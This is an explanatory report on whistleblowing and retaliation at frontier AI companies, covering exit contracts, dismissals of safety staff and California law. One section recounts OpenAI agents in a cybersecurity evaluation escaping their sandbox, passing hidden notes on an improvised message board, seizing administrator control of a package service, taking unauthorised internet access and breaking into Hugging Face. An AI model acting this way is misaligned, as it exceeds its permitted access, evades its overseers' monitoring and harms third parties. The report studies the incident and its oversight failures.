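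Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, the company published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of the framework, which led to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The rules give staff a specific way to allege that Anthropic has broken its main safety promise, but they do not cover dangers the framework fails to address. Anthropic has described its wider reporting arrangements more briefly. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, noted that the three channels include confidentiality protections. Anthropic had also told the institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, about technical safeguards for confidentiality and protection for people who report externally.

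xAI told the same institute that it had a policy but kept it private. Its stated reason, as recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since most such policies apply mainly to a company's own workers, and job applicants and regulators may still want to know what protection those workers have. AIWI argues that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

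Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders cannot check whether a report can reach the board or how the companies handle alleged breaches of their safety frameworks. The little outside evidence on Google is unfavourable. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that ranked Google among the bottom three, though it assessed Google as a whole, not its AI laboratory.

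None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them or what later happens to the people who made them. AIWI also found no regular outside review of outcomes. In their open letter of June 2024, current and former employees proposed an anonymous process for reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". OpenAI now offers an anonymous line and allows reports to regulators, but its procedure still doesn't include an independent organisation.

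Staff may also not know about or trust their company's internal channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that many did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. Another person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives quotations and general impressions but no figures, and it campaigns for the companies to change. However, Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 who helped organise the 2024 letter, said he had not feared speaking out internally (O'Brien, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*).

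### GPT-4 in Bing

The earliest well-documented failure of an internal safeguard at OpenAI involved a test of GPT-4 that Saunders and Kokotajlo cited in their letter. In 2022, new OpenAI models needed approval from a safety board before release. Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India before the board had approved it.

When Kokotajlo made the claim in The New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft denied it. Platformer noted that the claim rested on what "some employees believed". Microsoft reversed its position after Kokotajlo's report and further questions from the press, according to Warren and Trahan.

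The reversal is good evidence that the test took place and that an insider's account was more accurate than a large company's first denial. The case is less informative about OpenAI's reporting channels, because the Integrity Line did not yet exist in 2022 and none of the accounts describes an employee filing a complaint that OpenAI then rejected. The case also shows that one company's internal approval procedure may not bind a business partner that already has access to the model. No one has reported that the Indian test harmed anybody.

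### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests.

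The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the longer version of the story in Business Standard, the employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards. "Ignored" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the executives answered the warning but, on this account, put the release schedule first.

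The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection. However, the employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper did not report which specific measures they had asked for. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from Altman.

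OpenAI had published its own account a month earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI described a series of signals that its staff and monitoring tools had picked up before the breach:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an AI agent, a model working on its own through a series of steps, use an improvised message board. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.
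- **27 June:** A security tool detected suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
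- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Between 10 and 13 July the agents used login credentials they had found online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to reach the platform's internal systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

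OpenAI says it missed the signals because information did not reach the right people. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" who handled the incident of 5 July, although a team had seen agents using it in May. It conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

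OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. This was part of the difficulty, because a responder looking for an intrusion can fix a software flaw and consider the matter settled, but these agents had learned to look for such flaws and soon found another.

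The emails suggest a different failure from the May observation, which never reached the leaders who needed it. The employees' warning reached top executives but did not change their decision. Better escalation would help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires someone with the authority to overrule executives on a release date. OpenAI's board committee might have had that authority, but the published accounts don't indicate that the warning reached it.

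Filing a formal report might not have helped the two employees. They had already used the normal business channels that OpenAI recommends for safety concerns when they wrote to the executives. If they had gone to Compliance instead, the reviewers would have asked whether the right decision-makers had enough information. The executives could have answered that they knew of the concern and had decided to go ahead. Compliance could still have escalated the concern to the board committee, but the policy would not have required it to.

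Two findings by OpenAI suggest that closer monitoring might have prevented the breach, which supports the employees. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses on released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In late October, according to Constantin, it added that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the events. The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors should do well on the same events. Stopping the breach would also have required someone to act on the alert, which on-call staff had declined to do in June.

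Outside reviewers did not settle how OpenAI had handled the warnings. OpenAI said external advisers were helping with its review and the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Their report ran to 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes most of the attack on Hugging Face but not the May observation, the June alert or the employees' emails.

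In a letter of 10 August released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 members of Congress asked Altman 23 questions. The sixth was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of such an incident, and what it had done in response. They also asked whether OpenAI had rules for escalating incidents to its leaders and whether staff had followed them. OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings, according to the follow-up letter that Casar and 19 colleagues sent in October.

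David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, has described the same pressure to release. He left the company and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, he wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without the level of care he thought necessary. His account is an opinion about the company's culture and does not confirm what happened to the two emails.

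### Whether internal objection ever works

Few public cases show an employee at a frontier AI company changing a safety decision through an internal channel. The closest example in OpenAI's account is the 5 July response, when staff shut down the compromised service within a day. But the intrusion was obvious, and nobody had to persuade an executive to delay a product.

This shortage of successes is hard to interpret. If a researcher persuades a manager to repeat a test or postpone a launch, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. People who fail to persuade their managers are more likely to resign and write letters. The companies could correct this imbalance by publishing anonymised outcomes of concerns raised internally. AIWI says that just over half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

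There is some evidence from other industries that internal reporting can work. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies may attract more of them. It is also often much clearer whether a company broke the rules behind such fines than whether an AI model is safe enough to test. An accountant who finds a false invoice can point to a law, while the two OpenAI employees had to argue about how much monitoring was enough.

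AIWI also warns that reporting carries personal risks, citing research that found internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that people can face retaliation even if they keep a complaint inside the company, but it doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to an agency. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern.

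### Complaints about lobbying

The published channels are mainly for concerns that a company has broken the law or its own policies or, at OpenAI, that its technology could cause harm. A complaint that the company is lobbying for a bad law is of a different kind.

OpenAI does not list lobbying under either misconduct or safety concerns. Bribing an official would count as corruption and breaking a lobbying law as misconduct, but lawfully opposing a safety bill is neither. It also fits poorly within the definition of a safety concern, which covers harm from the company's "technology products, models, or services".

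An employee could still file a complaint arguing that fighting a safety law threatens OpenAI's ability to carry out its mission. OpenAI encourages staff to speak up about decisions that do this, and it welcomes reports of misconduct not on its list. But Compliance could close the complaint by finding that the appropriate people had made a policy decision, and OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

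Anthropic's published rules cover breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an objection to its position on a bill would qualify only if that position broke the policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published enough for outsiders to tell whether such an objection would qualify. None of the five companies has publicly offered a channel for complaints about lawful lobbying.

Companies have a reasonable case for excluding lobbying from their hotlines, which exist to catch wrongdoing and danger and would work badly if employees used them to reopen every political decision they disliked. Staff can still argue with managers or organise among themselves about lobbying, as they can about political spending. But nobody has to investigate or answer their objections, so a company cannot fairly fault a former employee for taking a dispute about a bill to legislators without first using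 the hotline.

OpenAI permits employees to contact "legislative authorities such as Congress", but it promises protection to those who report in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. That definition would cover an employee who told a senator about unmonitored tests, but probably not one who wrote only to say that the company was wrong about a bill.

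## What speaking out can cost: contracts, equity and dismissal

Someone who resigns from OpenAI loses most of the protection in its policy on raising concerns but is still bound by the contracts they signed there. These contracts can limit what former employees say, and until May 2024 they put the equity those employees had earned at risk. Current staff can also lose their jobs for speaking out.

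### Confidentiality terms

A confidentiality agreement bars employees from revealing non-public information they learned at work. At an AI company, that can include the design of a model, the results of its safety tests, a planned release date or an email from an executive. The duty usually continues after the employee leaves. The agreement does not cover opinions or facts that are already public, so a former employee may be free to tell a legislator that the company is reckless but unable to give the example that would persuade them.

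Confidentiality agreements push former staff towards public evidence. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited press reports for nearly all the incidents in their SB 1047 letter. When current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why its allegations felt so thin. That may be right, but outsiders cannot test it, because people with no damaging secrets could have written the same letter.

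Under OpenAI's current policy, an employee could privately write to a senator with details that would count as misconduct if published in an open letter. An open letter puts more public pressure on the senator but may have to leave out the best evidence.

People who worry about AI safety also want some of this secrecy, because a rival or a foreign government could misuse a stolen model. The disagreement is mainly over whether confidentiality should also cover evidence of danger.

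### OpenAI's exit papers

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism even when the facts are public. Employers commonly buy this promise with severance pay, which the departing employee would not otherwise receive. OpenAI instead put at risk equity that its staff had already earned.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Signing also meant keeping the agreement itself secret, so the public could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of it or simply had no complaints. In their letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024), Warren and Trahan wrote that staff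 had to choose between "their financial future and their ability to speak out".

When Kokotajlo left in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have bound him to secrecy. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly what he had given up and why.

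Altman replied within a day of the Vox story that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the clause should never have been in the papers and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it does not prove that he read the clause or knew how staff were using it.

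OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. According to CNBC, it told them it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. On 31 July, Kwon told five senators OpenAI had voided the terms for all current and former employees. He said the company had informed them in May and sent another message in July.

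Kokotajlo did not lose his equity by refusing to sign. He could not have known that when he refused, and neither could those who signed to protect theirs. Even if Altman is right that OpenAI never used the clause, it may have kept employees silent, leaving the company no reason to use it.

### Control over share sales

Equity in a private company is hard to sell. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in 2024, so employees mostly sold them in tender offers, in which a company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. A company that chooses who may take part can put pressure on a critic by excluding them, without cancelling any of their shares.

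Documents that Vox published indicated that OpenAI could keep former employees out of its share sales. In June 2024, CNBC reported that former staff had lower limits than current staff on how much they could sell. OpenAI then changed its policy and told shareholders that both groups would have the same limit and could sell at the same time.

Excluding a former employee from a share sale is harder to recognise as punishment than cancelling their shares. The company does not have to accuse them of breaking a promise, and it can give an ordinary business reason for limiting the sale. The former employee still owns the equity but cannot use it to pay for a house or a lawyer. A policy of equal treatment reduces this risk as long as the company follows it, but the company can change the policy.

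### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen people published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they asked AI companies for four commitments. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. VentureBeat reprinted the letter in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

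| Requested commitment | OpenAI's position since then |
|---|---|
| Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not retaliate by interfering with vested economic benefits | Dropped its non-disparagement terms, promised not to cancel vested equity and equalised share sales |
| Create an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Runs an anonymous hotline and permits reports to regulators, but its procedure includes no independent body |
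| Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Says it supports debate and wants staff to raise safety concerns, mainly through internal channels |
| Do not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed | Treats unauthorised disclosure to the press and other third parties as misconduct |

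The phrase "vested economic benefits" matters because it covers share sales as well as cancelled shares.

The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories conceded that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. But an individual employee would still decide whether that process had failed and whether the secret concerned a real risk, and nobody can take back a mistaken leak. Yet without this protection, the company alone decides what the public learns about a danger that no law yet requires it to disclose.

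OpenAI's spokeswoman told The New York Times the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology" and would keep talking to governments and others. OpenAI also pointed to its hotline but did not accept the four commitments as a package. Google declined to comment.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's agreements also led to a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. On 1 July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, alleging "systemic violations" of an SEC rule that forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible securities offence. As quoted by the Office of Senator Warren, they accused OpenAI of:

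- using non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reports to the SEC;
- requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- requiring staff to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- making staff give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The consent requirement affects contact with officials more directly than the other terms do. An employee who has to ask permission warns the company that a report is coming and lets it refuse.

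OpenAI had already begun to change its employment documents. Kwon told the senators that the employee handbook now stated that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local agency, and prohibited retaliation. The whistleblowers had argued beforehand that such reforms would not be enough and that the SEC needed to act to deter other AI companies. Warren and Trahan asked Altman which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The answer matters because a handbook does little to protect an employee whose signed contract says the opposite.

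The complaint's public effects were mainly in Congress. Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* recounts that in July five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Altman about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks. They also had a report that OpenAI had rushed testing of its latest model. They noted in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* that OpenAI required its suppliers to adopt strict non-retaliation policies, and asked whether it followed such policies itself. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May.

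The SEC's response to the complaint is harder to establish, because the agency investigates in private and can close a case without ever disclosing it. In September 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for similar terms in separation agreements, which made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would have little effect on a large AI company, though the publicity might have more.

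### Exit terms at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but says it never tied them to equity. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the online forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June. He added that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

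Anthropic similarly promised, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. This meets much of the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter. But the protection is for safety concerns, so a former employee who accused Anthropic of lobbying dishonestly over a bill might have to show that the accusation was about safety.

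Meta has enforced a non-disparagement term against a prominent critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because her severance agreement appeared to forbid it. Meta said that the book mixed old claims with false accusations and that it had dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Despite the order, she was able to testify to a Senate subcommittee in April. Her work was not mainly on AI, but the case shows that such a clause can restrict someone years after they leave.

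### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined it. Wang was a programme manager.

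Both sides agree that this was the official reason, but the researchers deny doing anything wrong. Each has described a different explanation from the company.

| Researcher | Explanation the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
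| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting work, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the investigation, which appeared in The Wall Street Journal. In September, The Information described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

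The team reportedly found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other organisation that had examined the breach. They had set their messages to delete automatically. OpenAI suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is unclear whether this is the same material.

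The reported phone check does not prove a leak. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, and researchers who discuss security flaws have a good reason to do so. The setting also destroys evidence that might have cleared them. An employer can fairly ask why staff discussed company work in messages that leave no record, but a personal phone also holds conversations with family, doctors and perhaps lawyers or journalists. An employee who expects the company to ask for their phone may stop talking to outsiders altogether.

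The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and others. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They also wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

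OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Both sides therefore say they want the same policies, but they disagree about what the three people did.

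OpenAI has alleged repeated violations without describing any of them. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with METR, an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. But according to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the firings to their communication with METR. Korbak says that this communication was the only reason he heard. If OpenAI had put that reason in writing, his account would be strong evidence of confusion or pretext, but for now it is his recollection against the company's statement.

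The researchers' account also leaves unclear whether Balesni shared confidential information. They wrote in the letter that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", so he evidently did share some materials. He and OpenAI could disagree in good faith about whether what remained was still confidential. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the materials, and OpenAI may be reluctant to reveal them if it thinks they contain secrets.

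Even if the researchers were telling the truth, the law might not have protected them. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X that California's protections against dismissal cover reports to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. He knew of no law that covered disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. He withheld judgment on the firings until more facts emerged.

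Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. As Constantin reported, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and requested a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent eleven sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November.

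These are the right questions, but the lawmakers couldn't make OpenAI answer them because they were in the House minority and could not issue a subpoena on their own. OpenAI had answered Casar's August letter about the Hugging Face breach, but his office called the response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

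OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year, after it dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had warned that this "adult mode" would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Demand Progress that drew on The Wall Street Journal.

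OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections to the product launch and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that she called the charge "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, stress that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. Her opposition, her dismissal and the company's stated reason are on record, but it is still disputed whether she discriminated against anyone and whether OpenAI would have kept her if she had supported the launch.

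The reason a company gives for a dismissal can do lasting damage whether or not it is true. News reports tied the executive's dismissal to sexual discrimination, and a future employer cannot easily check the charge. An accusation of mishandling secrets will worry any AI company considering Korbak, Balesni or Wang, and AI companies are the main employers for people with their skills. Wang wrote that staff inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. Giving no reason leaves room for such rumours, but giving a detailed one may harm the person more.

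### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To show retaliation, a dismissed employee has to connect the dismissal to something they said. The executive's best public evidence is timing. But objecting to risky launches is part of a safety executive's job, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. The timing would be more persuasive if OpenAI had known of the discrimination complaint for months and acted on it only after she opposed adult mode. Those dates are in personnel files, which companies keep private partly to protect the people who complain.

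An employer can also have more than one motive. OpenAI might have had a genuine complaint against the executive and also been glad to lose an opponent of the product. Her case would look much stronger if other managers had kept their jobs after similar complaints, but she is unlikely to find out unless a court orders the company to hand over its records.

The researchers' case is also difficult because the conduct OpenAI punished overlaps with the conduct they defend. The executive's objections and her alleged discrimination were separate acts. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI fired them for talking to outside safety researchers, while OpenAI says it fired them for how they handled information. Both descriptions could apply to the same conversation. The wording of OpenAI's rules and how strictly it applied them to others would matter more than the timing. If colleagues sent comparable material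 to outside researchers on approved business and nobody objected, the rule would look like an excuse. Wang's alleged offence was different, so proof about the Signal chats would not decide her case.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security. He says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for it and later told him the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. A written record of that remark would be close to direct proof that the memo led to his firing. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The alleged leak was a document he had shared with three outside researchers, which he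 describes as harmless brainstorming.

The resemblance between the 2024 and 2026 cases has two plausible explanations. OpenAI may use its confidentiality rules against staff who criticise it, or safety researchers may break those rules more often than other employees because their field depends on exchanging ideas with people at other organisations. A list of everyone OpenAI has disciplined for sharing information, including people who never criticised the company, would help show which explanation is right. A court or regulator could demand that list, but many employment disputes are settled privately before that happens.

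## What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, so an employee who believes an AI company dismissed them for speaking out can sue for retaliation only if a more specific law covers what they did. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and most state laws protect only people who report that someone has broken the law.

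Almost every whistleblower statute covers current employees, but some leave out former employees and contractors. Protection also depends on whether the speaker discloses a violation of the law, a danger that breaks no law, or only an opinion. A report to a regulator or a manager is usually protected, a letter to a legislator sometimes is, and an interview with a journalist rarely is. The usual remedies are reinstatement and lost pay, which are of little use to someone who resigned. A former employee is more likely to need protection from a lawsuit, a bad reference or a ban on selling shares.

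### Opinions and confidential facts

A letter that uses only public facts to support a bill mostly raises questions of free speech and contract law. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing the writer, but it does not restrict private companies. A company can usually dismiss an employee for what they say unless a statute forbids it, and it can sue a former employee for breaking a valid non-disparagement agreement.

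Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code give current employees some protection by forbidding employers to control their political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. An engineer dismissed after publicly backing a bill that the company opposed could rely on these sections, but the company might answer that it dismissed the engineer for revealing secrets.

If a former employee's letter discloses a confidential test result, the company can claim that the writer broke a confidentiality agreement and disclosed a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because the company keeps it secret. To answer those claims, the writer needs a whistleblower statute or an exception in trade secret law. A letter can contain both confidential and non-confidential material, so the law may protect only parts of it.

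### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to the text published by the legal website FindLaw, employers may not retaliate against employees for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. Employees may disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or any public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

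A legislative committee holding a hearing would probably count as such a public body. A single senator who receives a private letter might not, and it is unclear whether a legislator's office counts as a government agency. Poulson's 2018 letter to a Senate committee, sent two days before its hearing, fits the wording better than Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter to a governor and two legislative leaders.

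The section also gives former employees little protection. It forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report made in an earlier job, but no clause covers an old employer who retaliates after the person has left. It does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a company could argue that the section does not protect disclosing a test result, even one that reveals a violation.

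An employee who wins can recover legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, as well as other remedies. California has also made retaliation easier to prove. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a state law, SB 497, under which a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. This presumption could help someone like the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections, but only if those objections were about a suspected violation of the law.

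### SB 53

California extended these rights in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though larger training runs have probably added others since.

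SB 53 helps all employees indirectly by making more conduct illegal. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5, whatever their job.

One of the new rules could apply to lobbying. It bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company told legislators that its model could not help build a biological weapon when its own tests had shown otherwise, an employee could report the statement to the Attorney General. Opposing a bill does not by itself break the rule.

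When someone reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only a smaller group, "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. LawAI notes that a court could read the definition to include either anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

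The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

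- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. LawAI criticises the single-incident requirement because a model could endanger hundreds of people through separate events without meeting it. The definition also does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large, unless the model escapes control.

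The test can be hard to apply, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and left their test environment, which is the type of conduct the test covers. But an employee who had foreseen the breach would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Showing that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its published safety framework would have been simpler, because that would violate SB 53 and any employee could report it.

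Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not name state legislators or the governor, to whom former employees have often written, and LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature or the governor after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the employee does not control whether this happens. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

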